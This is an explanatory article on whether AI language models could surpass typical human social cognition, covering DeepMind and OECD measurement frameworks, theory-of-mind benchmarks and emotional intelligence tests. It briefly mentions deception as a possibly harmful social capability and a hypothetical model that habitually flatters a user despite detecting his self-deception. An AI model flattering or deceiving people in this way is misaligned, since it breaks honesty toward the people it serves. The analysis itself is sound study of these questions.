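# Whether machines could surpass typical human social understanding

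## What social cognition is and what surpassing a typical person would mean

Social cognition is the ability to interpret social information and respond to it appropriately. It includes noticing that a friend is upset, working out why, and finding something helpful to say. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Since large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, came into wide use, researchers have also given social tests to machines, and the results have led to debate about whether a machine could deal with people better than most people do.

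Part of that argument is about measurement: which tasks to set, which people to compare the machine with, and what score would count as better. The rest is philosophical and is about what we could conclude about the machine from a good score. Both parts depend on definitions that writers on the subject often leave vague.

### The three parts of social cognition

In March 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which defines social cognition for the purpose of testing machines. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The paper divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several building blocks. The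 paper divides social cognition into three parts.

Social perception is the interpretation of cues such as facial expression, tone of voice and posture. For example, a woman who asks her brother how his interview went might infer that it went badly if he says "fine" in a flat voice and his shoulders drop.

Theory of mind is reasoning about what others believe, want, feel and intend. Suppose a manager moves a meeting to another room while one of her staff is on leave. To predict that he will go to the old room, she has to keep track of where he thinks the meeting is as well as where it actually is.

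People use social skills to act well with others. These skills include following norms, cooperating, negotiating and persuading. For example, two flatmates who both want the larger bedroom might negotiate that one takes it and pays more of the rent. Burnell and colleagues also include deception, and note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities, depending on the context.

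The parts of social cognition usually work together, but a person can be better at one than another. Some people read others' feelings accurately and then say the wrong thing. The gap can be wider in a machine, because a system that receives only typed text has no face or voice to interpret. Burnell and colleagues treat the direct intake of text as a kind of perception with no exact human equivalent. This matters for social tests because many of them are short written stories. If a story includes the words "she frowned", the writer has already perceived the expression, so the reader mostly needs theory of mind.

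The definition covers only what a system accomplishes, so a machine could meet it using methods quite unlike a human's.

### What a large language model is

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Given a passage, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable, repeating this across an enormous body of writing. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

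A network at this stage can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore usually train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with rewards for responses that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Many recent models also accept images and sound. Nobody needs to write in rules about jealousy or tact. Whatever ability a model has to deal with them comes largely from the novels, advice columns and online quarrels in its training text, which would be hard to predict without some understanding of why people act as they do. How deep that understanding goes is disputed.

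How these systems are built affects how they should be tested. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material supplied for the current task. A model can use what someone told it ten minutes earlier in the same conversation, but its parameters don't change, so it needs an additional mechanism to remember that person next month. Its training text may also contain published psychology tests and their answers.

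### What "surpass" means

Burnell and colleagues propose to measure systems in three steps. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, form of response and access to outside tools. Then they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outscores, so a system that outscores 70 per cent is at the 70th percentile.

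The tasks should be held out, meaning that testers keep them private so that neither questions nor solutions end up in the training text. A model that has seen a puzzle with its solution may simply reproduce the solution, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on puzzles it has not seen. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent party to audit the tasks and results, and they want each faculty tested in several formats, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores in both people and machines.

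For the human baseline, they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree. They chose this group because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and typically improve through schooling. The choice is defensible, but it excludes adults with less schooling. If schooling goes with better scores on social tasks, this group's median is somewhat higher than the median for all adults, and exceeding it is a harder test than surpassing the typical person. Comparing a machine with university students changes the baseline again.

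Claims that a machine has "surpassed humans" also differ in which humans they mean. To surpass the typical person, a system has to beat the median, the score that splits the sample in half. A high percentile in a general sample doesn't show that a system beats experts, since a thousand randomly chosen adults may not include a single hostage negotiator or child psychiatrist. That comparison takes a separate study. Beating every individual is harder still, and harder to establish. DeepMind researchers once defined a superhuman system as one that "outperforms 100% of humans". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, objected in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) that such definitions are abstract and difficult to measure in practice. Burnell and colleagues instead describe a profile at the 99th percentile,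 and remark that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify. The best score depends on who took part, and testing ten times as many people will probably raise it but will hardly change the median.

The OECD also distinguishes two ways of being superhuman. A system is quantitatively superhuman if it does what people do, but faster or more accurately, and qualitatively superhuman if it does things people cannot do. Surpassing the typical person at social tasks requires only the quantitative kind.

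A percentile still leaves some things out. Burnell and colleagues list response speed separately from the ten faculties, and it matters a lot in conversation. Even well-chosen condolences can seem wrong after a forty-second silence. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model that can detect a user's self-deception may still habitually flatter him. And because these systems are partly random, the same model can give very different answers to the same task on different runs, so a score slightly above the median may be due to chance.

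### One system, two verdicts

Whether a system surpasses the typical person can depend on how its scores for the three parts are combined. For example, leaving social skills aside for simplicity, a hypothetical system might score at the 90th percentile in theory of mind and the 20th in social perception. Its average is 55, so it surpasses the typical person by that measure. But it fails if it must beat the median on every part, because about four in five adults read faces and voices better than it does.

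The average also depends on the weights. It falls below 50 when theory of mind makes up less than about 43 per cent of the total weight. A test battery with seven written puzzles about beliefs for every three face-reading tasks would put this system at 69, while the reverse proportions would put it at 41. Written puzzles are cheap to produce, so a tester who uses whatever tests are available may set the weights without meaning to.

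Averaging hides weaknesses that would matter a lot in practice. The invented system, for example, might write excellent letters but do very badly at a bedside. However, most people would also fail a rule that requires passing every part. If the three parts varied independently in the population, only one adult in eight would be above the median on all of them. The parts are probably correlated, which raises that share, but it stays under half unless the correlation is perfect. A machine could therefore fail the strict rule and still be better overall than most adults.

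Burnell and colleagues lean towards the strict rule across the ten faculties. They argue that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They leave open how to combine results within a single faculty, mentioning simple aggregation and item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability by accounting for each item's difficulty. For social cognition, the safest practice is to report the parts separately and treat any single figure with suspicion.

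The protocol is also still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues profiled hypothetical systems, and they list social cognition among the areas where existing tests leave large gaps. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a competition offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the widest gaps, including social cognition.

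### The OECD's rating

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, cover nine abilities, each on a scale from 1, for problems long since solved, to 5, for systems that replicate every aspect of the human ability. *Overview of current AI capabilities* places AI at level 2 for social interaction as of November 2024.

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the OECD's experts considered, reaches level 2 because of its strong social memory, but it has no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at level 2. It has a body, basic perception and a basic identity, but is much weaker than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

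The rating is based on seven dimensions. Embodiment, social memory and identity describe the social setting a system can handle, and communication, affective skills, perception and problem solving describe what it can do there. The OECD illustrates the levels with everyday tasks. At level 2, a system recognises individuals and applies past experience to recurring problems. At level 3, it can coordinate who goes first at an intersection. At level 4, it can catch a waiter's attention or judge when to interrupt a group.

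The scale does not mark where a typical adult would stand, so a rating of "2 out of 5" does not mean "below the typical person". Level 5 calls for "unlimited, adaptive social memory", which no human has, and the OECD concedes that its scales sometimes compare machines with average people and sometimes with experts. The evidence is also thin, because few benchmarks address social interaction in its full complexity, and expert judgement fills the gaps. The chapter's unqualified claim that AI lacks theory of mind seems too sweeping, since the language scale in the same publication places leading language models at level 3, whose description includes some social reasoning. Direct tests of theory of mind deserve more weight than either the claim or the level 3 rating.

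The rating is also almost two years old, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and named keeping them up to date as a priority for 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper of May 2026, maps the indicators onto occupations and finds current AI furthest from jobs that require, among other things, interpersonal understanding and contextual judgement. This finding doesn't independently confirm the rating, because the measure is built on the indicators. The OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the new measure in June 2026 but gave no revised level for social interaction.

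### When a body counts

The two instruments can rate the same machine differently. A hypothetical voice system on a crisis line might outscore 95 per cent of adults on every social task in a large battery, including tasks that involve judging faces from video. The DeepMind approach would place it at the 95th percentile on those scores alone. On the OECD scale it could not reach level 5, whatever its scores, because the OECD holds that full human social interaction is embodied, extends over time and takes place between distinct individuals. Whether it could reach level 4 is unclear, because one OECD chapter requires a system to have most aspects of a level, while another refers to all of them.

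Some social tasks, such as catching a waiter's eye, require a body. A system without one fails them, and a test that counts only results will record the failure if it includes those tasks. The disagreement arises only because the OECD also treats embodiment as a separate dimension, so lacking a body lowers a system's rating even if it does every task well. Including that dimension may be correct as an account of human social life, but the rating then combines how well a machine performs with what kind of thing it is.

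### Four separate questions

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and that AI researchers often conflate it with other parts of human psychology, such as motivation and feeling. They say people tend to define it by pointing to whatever most humans have. Social understanding has the same problem. In humans it comes with a nervous system, a living body and an evolutionary past, and pointing to humans does not show which of these it depends on. The OECD drafted a separate indicator for consciousness, which it included in its technical report but left out of the beta release, and it kept embodiment and identity in the social scale.

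To measure whether a machine calms frightened patients more reliably than the typical adult could, researchers would compare it with a stated sample of people doing the same job under the same conditions.

The machine's score does not establish whether it understands the patients. Two systems might earn the same score, one by keeping track of what each patient fears and the other by repeating phrases that worked in similar transcripts. Testing both on unfamiliar cases might reveal the difference, though some philosophers think that no amount of good behaviour could settle whether a machine understands.

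What a machine is made of and whether it is alive are separate questions, though people often treat them as a single difference between humans and computers. A plant, for example, is alive but has no neurons. Someone who thinks silicon is no obstacle to understanding may still think that a machine with nothing to lose, which cannot starve or die, could never grasp what a frightened patient fears.

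Origin is also a separate question from material. Human social abilities evolved over a very long time under pressures that no engineer chose, whereas companies build language models on purpose within months. If a laboratory assembled an exact living duplicate of a nurse, cell for cell, the duplicate would do her job as well as she does and be made of the same living material, but it would have a different history. Philosophers disagree about whether history alone can determine what a state of mind is about.

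## Working out what other people believe and intend

Theory of mind is the easiest of the three parts of social cognition to test in a language model, because psychologists already had short written stories for testing it in people.

### The false-belief task and its relatives

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the false-belief task. In the version in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The person taking the test has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

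The reader has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and what Maxi has seen. Maxi did not see the move, so he still believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard and will look for it there. Children begin to get this right at about four. Younger children tend to name the green cupboard, where the chocolate really is.

The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If he had watched the move, a reader could answer correctly by naming the chocolate's location, without thinking about Maxi. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) takes two conditions for a valid test from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The other person's state of mind must differ from the test-taker's own, and the test-taker must not be able to reach the answer by a process easier than reasoning about minds. Such easier processes are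 hard to rule out when the test-taker is a machine.

Higher-order tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Maxi secretly watches through the window as his mother moves the chocolate. He now knows that it is in the green cupboard, but she has the second-order belief that he thinks it is in the blue one. If his sister has seen both of them, she can hold a third-order belief about what their mother thinks Maxi thinks. Most adults can follow a few levels of this before they lose track.

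Other tests measure whether a reader understands faux pas and hints. A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know something. For example, a guest might call the curtains hideous, unaware that the host sewed them. To spot it, a reader has to notice both the guest's ignorance and the host's feelings. In a hint, the speaker means something other than the literal words, as when someone shivering beside an open window says "it's cold in here" because they want it closed.

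### Early results

The first well-known results date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the models involved. For Michal Kosinski's 2024 study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) instead reports that Kosinski found the older GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent, like a nine-year-old. It would be odd for the older model to be three years ahead, and Kosinski circulated an early version of the study in 2023, so the two accounts probably describe different versions. Both compare the models with children, a much lower standard than the typical adult.

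Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with human participants on a broad set of established tests. GPT-4 matched people at understanding false beliefs and did better than them at understanding irony and other non-literal speech. Street and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM reached adult or near-adult levels on tests of higher-order beliefs.

Other early comparisons were less favourable to the models. In 2023 Max van Duijn and colleagues gave advanced tests to eleven models and to children aged 7 to 10, and most of the models did worse than the children on some tasks. On ToMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of theory of mind, GPT-4 scored about ten points below the human figure of 85.4 per cent.

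### The transparent bag

Tomer Ullman (2023) showed how fragile such scores could be. He began with a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. Ullman then made the bag transparent. Now she can see the popcorn, so the right answer to what she thinks is in the bag changes from chocolate to popcorn. Models of the GPT-3 generation, which could answer the standard story correctly, failed on changes like this one.

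Later models do better. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, because newer models might have been trained on his. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. In one story, a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains toys, and the text adds "so you can see what is inside". GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with its reasoning switched on all got full marks.

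The models did badly on two other stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves the room, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. When Adu returns, he can see the flower in the aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got none. In the other, similar story, the flower is first on top of a chest and then a suitcase, in plain view both times, and every model scored zero. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

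Ullman took such failures as evidence that the model uses a shortcut, recognising the outline of a familiar puzzle and giving the usual answer. Claude's summary fits that account. De Haan and colleagues think the models can reason about beliefs but have trouble picturing the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes the related point that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

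The shoe-box result gives the second account some support, since the models succeeded when the text said explicitly that the contents were visible. But the flower stories are also much closer in outline to Maxi's, so the shortcut account predicts the same pattern. Adding "he can see the flower from the door" to the flower stories could help separate the two accounts. A model that had only failed to picture the scene should then pass, while a model following the outline would probably still fail.

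### When familiarity helps and when it hurts

Data contamination occurs when test material appears in a model's training text. Kosinski's new stories guard against this, but a new story can still follow the outline of a familiar test, and models clearly recognize that outline. De Haan and colleagues found that models sometimes identified the task in their reasoning as a classic false-belief test.

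Knowing the usual outline of a false-belief story raises a model's score on ordinary versions and may lower it on altered ones. Altered tests also go out of date. Ullman's paper is freely available, so a 2026 model may have trained on his exact stories, and solving them would be weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

A model can also score well on a test that asks only about false beliefs by assuming that characters are usually mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from 2025 on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of questions about where characters think objects are. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, answered every false-belief question correctly but was right only 36 per cent of the time when the character's belief was true. GPT-4o, which had no such reasoning training, scored 38.5 per cent on false beliefs and 80.5 per cent on true ones.

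### What a fair human comparison needs

De Haan and colleagues tested no people, so their study doesn't show how well adults would handle Ullman's seemingly trivial changes. They say their two hardest stories may be less trivial than they look. The flower stories also include the statement that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room", and an adult reading quickly might well take that as a cue to name the old location.

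Adults make mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories too. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, in which adults predicted where a mistaken character would search for an object. Those who knew where the object was overestimated the chance that the character would search there. A model without this bias would beat people on the test, but it might still be worse at predicting people if it assumed they lacked the bias too.

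A fair comparison would give adults both the ordinary and the altered stories, under the same conditions as the machine, and measure how far each side's score falls. The stories would include true beliefs as well as false ones. When de Haan and colleagues asked Claude, with its reasoning off, to explain a wrong answer, it sometimes revised it and they gave it partial credit, so people would need the same chance to reconsider.

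One recent test that does include people is ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice questions with deliberate traps, from *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026). In one question, Mike sees a hammer lying on a transparent box and leaves, and Mary moves the hammer into the box. Test-takers must say where Mary thinks Mike will believe the hammer is when he returns. The answer is in the box, because she knows he can see through it. Another question involves a hint. Jack, studying in a library, praises his friend's music and offers her his headphones. The keyed answer is that he wants her to turn the volume down.

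People scored 89 per cent overall, DeepSeek-R1 61, OpenAI's o3 59 and GPT-5 56. In the category that includes faux pas, irony and white lies, people scored 94 per cent and GPT-5 71. People did much better than models that were recent at the time, but Wu and colleagues call these people "human experts", so the comparison isn't with typical adults.

Some of the answers are also doubtful. In one story, Isabella loves rainforests, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites a third person, Ethan, on a trip. The answer marked correct is a museum tour, but DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which seems at least as reasonable. GPT-5 scored 26 per cent on questions about intentions, roughly what guessing among four options would give, while people scored 90 per cent. Either these questions expose a serious weakness or some of them depend on conventions that the model doesn't share. Finding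 out which would require new answers from independent people.

### Does training models to reason help?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, usually by rewarding answers that software can check, as in mathematics. Two papers from early 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this training helps with theory of mind.

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps language models work out what other people believe and intend. Their best evidence comes from Claude, because they could test it with reasoning switched on and off. On the altered stories, Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. On a test of nested beliefs and memory, it scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 92 without. They conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it was already capable of finding, and doubt that it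 adds a new kind of social reasoning. The evidence is thin, since the comparison uses one model and a small number of questions.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. HiToM tests reasoning about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the reasoning model first in each pair.

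| Reasoning / non-reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 / GPT-4o | 74.7 / 60.7 | 81.7 / 82.2 | 81.8 / 79.7 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4o | 54.7 / 60.7 | 79.2 / 82.2 | 80.3 / 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9 / 69.4 | 74.9 / 78.2 | 80.1 / 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on / off | 48.1 / 55.8 | 64.8 / 70.5 | 72.9 / 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on / off | 68.0 / 58.6 | 71.4 / 73.2 | 77.5 / 75.4 |

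The reasoning models scored higher than their counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every comparison on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. Some of their scores fell steeply when questions involved more levels of nested belief. On fourth-order questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 19.6 per cent right, compared with 60.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

The papers disagree partly because they tested different models. De Haan and colleagues based their case on Claude, which Gong and colleagues did not test. Even the scores of two sizes of Qwen3 moved in opposite directions on HiToM. The tasks matter too, since the same five pairs gave opposite results on ToMBench and ToMATO.

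The answer format had the most striking effect. HiToM questions typically come with fifteen answer options. With these options, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.7 to 48.1 per cent. When Gong and colleagues removed them, reasoning raised the score from 51.0 to 62.9. Gong and colleagues found that the reasoning models had been searching the options for one they could justify instead of working forward from the story. De Haan and colleagues mostly used open questions, which don't encourage this.

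Gong and colleagues also blame overthinking. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's score fell from 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 per cent at its highest. But some responses may have been cut off before the answer. The paper gives a maximum output of 2,048 tokens for models where the limit was adjustable, which at four or five characters a token is roughly the length at which the errors cluster. This is only a suspicion, because the paper does not mention responses being cut off, and one of its captions describes the original models as running without a token limit. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would settle it.

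DeepSeek-R1's scores on the same benchmarks also differ between studies. On HiToM, Wu and colleagues got 70.6 per cent and Gong and colleagues got 54.9. On ToMBench, Wu and colleagues got the lower score, 68.3 per cent against 80.1. When the testing set-up alone can change a model's score by about twelve points or more, a three-point gap between two models means very little. Reasoning probably helps with short stories and open questions, but it is too early to say whether it helps or harms theory of mind in general.

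### Choosing the same word

Researchers at Google have tried to avoid familiar stories entirely by basing a test on Schelling points (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Sally-Anne*). A Schelling point is a choice that people make without communicating because each expects the others to make it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the big clock. In the test, the best choice depends on who knows what.

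Two copies of a model play together, one as a tailor and the other as a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they pick the same word.

- If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realise this.
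- If neither knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "bicycle", because it doesn't depend on either role.

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading model in the test, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most other models made that choice in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, which is poor but better than the roughly 6 per cent expected from random picking. When neither player knew anything, most models failed almost completely unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that help. Models often treated private knowledge as something their partner also had.

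The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether any model beats the typical person. Rocca and colleagues propose testing pairs of people next. A human baseline is especially important here because the expected answers come from the researchers' own analysis of the game, and two real adults might not settle on "bicycle" either. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it. Each model played with a copy of itself, so the two players shared the same associations, unlike two strangers.

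### Predicting people and adapting to them

In the Schelling game, models sometimes described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word. Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do or what is in its mind, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. For example, a rock, paper, scissors player who can tell you that his opponent always plays rock, but who keeps playing scissors himself, has only the literal ability. Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* reports their finding that a high score on it does not guarantee functional ability.

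A milder form of the gap appears in Wu and colleagues' results on SimpleToM, a benchmark with separate questions about what a character knows, what she will do and how to judge her behaviour. GPT-5 was right about the character's state of mind 98 per cent of the time, about her next action 74 per cent and about the judgement 49 per cent. In another version, which apparently reminded the model of her state of mind first, it scored about 99 per cent on all three. So GPT-5 could work out what she knew but often failed to use that information without a reminder. That would be a serious fault in an assistant, because people don't usually give such reminders in ordinary life.

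People also sometimes fail to act on what they know about others. Someone may know that a friend hates surprises and still throw her a surprise party. To show that machines fail more often, researchers would need to test people on the same tasks.

### From passing the tests to having the ability

Arguments that language models have theory of mind usually start from their test scores. For such an argument to work, the models must score as well as people, they must do so by reasoning about minds, and a good score must mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

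The claim about scores holds for GPT-4 on some standard tests of false and higher-order beliefs. It fails on ToMBench-Hard, at least for the models Wu and colleagues tested. Nobody knows whether it holds on de Haan and colleagues' altered stories or in the Schelling game, because no people took part in either.

The claim about reasoning is harder to establish because familiar outlines, lists of options and a habit of assuming that characters are mistaken can all produce right answers without sound reasoning. Wu and colleagues also had people check the reasoning behind 80 answers. They found that when they trained Qwen3-8B only to reach the right answer, its final answers were often more accurate than the steps that led to them.

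But shortcuts don't fully explain these results. De Haan and colleagues' altered stories include a driver who can't read the road sign and a man whose friend has told him to ignore a label. Claude with reasoning got full marks on both, although no single memorised outline gives those answers. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 openly available models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know. Some experiments on models' internal workings also suggest that models represent a character's belief separately from the facts.

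The weakest premise is that a score means the same thing for a person and a machine. A short test can tell us a lot about a person because other abilities usually come with the one it measures. For example, we expect an adult who knows what a character believes to have a fair idea of what the character will do next. GPT-5's results on SimpleToM show that this expectation can fail for a machine, so researchers have to test each ability separately.

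It is just as risky to infer from a failed test that an ability is missing. Adults in Birch and Bloom's experiment made systematic errors when reasoning about false beliefs, yet nobody concludes that adults lack a theory of mind.

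## Reading emotions, faces and social situations

To comfort a colleague who has just lost his job, you have to judge how he feels and what would help, as well as know what he believes about his situation. Psychologists use the term "emotional intelligence" for the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. Many tests of it use short written stories with multiple-choice answers, so a language model can take them as easily as a false-belief test.

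### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 per cent, while people had averaged 56 per cent in the studies that introduced the tests. Newer versions have since replaced all six models.

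All five are situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and have the test-taker choose among several responses. In one question, Surbhi starts a new job where he knows nobody, and no one is particularly friendly. The test-taker picks the most effective action for him: having fun with his own friends outside work, concentrating on the job, making an effort to talk to people, or leaving for a better workplace. Most readers would probably choose talking to people, but somebody has to decide which answer is right, and the five tests do this in different ways.

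| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the best action for someone in a bad situation | Experts' choices | 52 | 78 |
| STEU | Say what someone probably feels, or what caused the feeling | A theory of what causes each emotion | 60 | 78 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and data | 67 | 85 |
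| GECo Regulation | Choose what you would think after a setback at work | Lists of helpful and harmful ways of thinking | 56 | 86 |
| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about someone else's emotion at work | A theory of conflict management | 45 | 75 |

Surbhi's question is from the STEM. In a question from the STEU, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The answer key follows appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event. Relief is the correct answer because something unwelcome has ended.

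One question in the GECo Management test describes a colleague who bursts into tears over his dismissal ten minutes before you have a meeting. The five options represent accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding, and each is the right answer to four of the test's twenty questions. A model that always chose the accommodating option would score 20 per cent, so the models' 75 per cent can't come from being nice to everyone.

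### How the answer key affects the comparison

Suppose the developers of a test always mark the most popular answer as correct, and 56 out of 100 people choose it on each question. The average person then scores 56 per cent, and a system that always gives the majority answer scores 100 per cent. The system leads by 44 points, even though it only gives answers that most people would give.

The effect can occur even when the split varies between questions. The average person's score is still the average share of people who choose the keyed answer. The majority system gets full marks on any question where the keyed answer is the most popular, and with five options an answer can be the most popular with 30 per cent of the votes.

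Psychologists call this kind of key consensus scoring. None of the five tests takes its key from a vote of the general public. The STEM comes closest, because its key depends on the answers a small group of experts chose. The other four have keys based on theory, which makes them less vulnerable to the problem, but a system that gives majority answers will still do very well on them if most people agree with the theory on most questions. Schlegel and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.46 between the questions people got right and those the models got right. They suggest that people and models use the cues in the stories in similar ways, but a model that had only learned the popular answers might produce a similar correlation. Scoring the majority answer of the human samples against each key would show how much of the models' lead this effect could explain.

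The human and model scores on the STEM may also have been calculated differently. In slides on the test's development, MacCann, one of its creators, describes a scoring method in which an answer earns the proportion of experts who chose it. An action preferred by 70 per cent of the experts earns 0.7 of a point, so nobody can reach 100 per cent. Schlegel and colleagues marked the models' answers right or wrong. If the original human average of 52 came from the proportional method, it isn't on the same scale as the models' 78. This may be what happened, because when Schlegel and colleagues gave a short version of the STEM to 90 British and American adults, they averaged 69. Against that average, the models' lead would be nine points instead of 26, although the short version may also be easier.

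The two GECo tests have a different weakness: they ask what you *would* think or do. In one question, you finish a big project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. Someone who would honestly think "my boss is always unfair" loses marks for saying so, even if he knows the thought is unhelpful. In GECo Regulation, test-takers pick two of four options and get half a point for one helpful and one harmful thought. Random choices would therefore earn 50 per cent on average, and people scored 56. Many of them probably described their real reactions while the models picked the recommended ones, since adults are unlikely to know almost nothing about helpful ways of thinking.

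The GECo tests produced the widest gaps, at 30 points each. The STEU and GEMOK-Blends avoid most of these problems, and the models led by 18 points on each, which is probably the fairest estimate of their advantage. However, the people tested weren't a representative sample of adults. The STEU sample was 200 Australian undergraduates, and the GEMOK-Blends sample was 180 workers recruited online. The newer samples of British and American adults scored 63 per cent on a short version of the STEU and 68 per cent on GEMOK-Blends, which would still leave the models well ahead.

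The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since all the questions in the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online. But copyright restricts the GECo Regulation questions, and the models did at least as well on those, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. People averaged 63 per cent on the new versions and 62 on the originals, but scores varied a lot between individual tests. People averaged 93 per cent on the new short STEM, while the average on GEMOK-Blends fell from 68 to 47. ChatGPT-4 wrote the answer keys too, so some of the low scores may reflect errors in the keys.

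In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, who work in aviation psychology at the German Aerospace Center, also found that some models could beat people at choosing how to behave in social situations.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 at least meets the standard for cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise and understand what another person feels. Their results support the claim that models contain a great deal of general knowledge about emotions. But the stories are short and contain all the relevant facts, whereas a real friend may leave out the most important one or say she's fine when she isn't.

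### Predicting what people find appropriate

Knowing the majority view doesn't always mean understanding a person. If 80 per cent of people think Alfonso is relieved but he is sad, the majority is wrong about him. Norms are different, because a norm exists only if enough people accept it. Someone who can tell what most people would think of laughing at a job interview has real social knowledge, of a kind most of us use every day.

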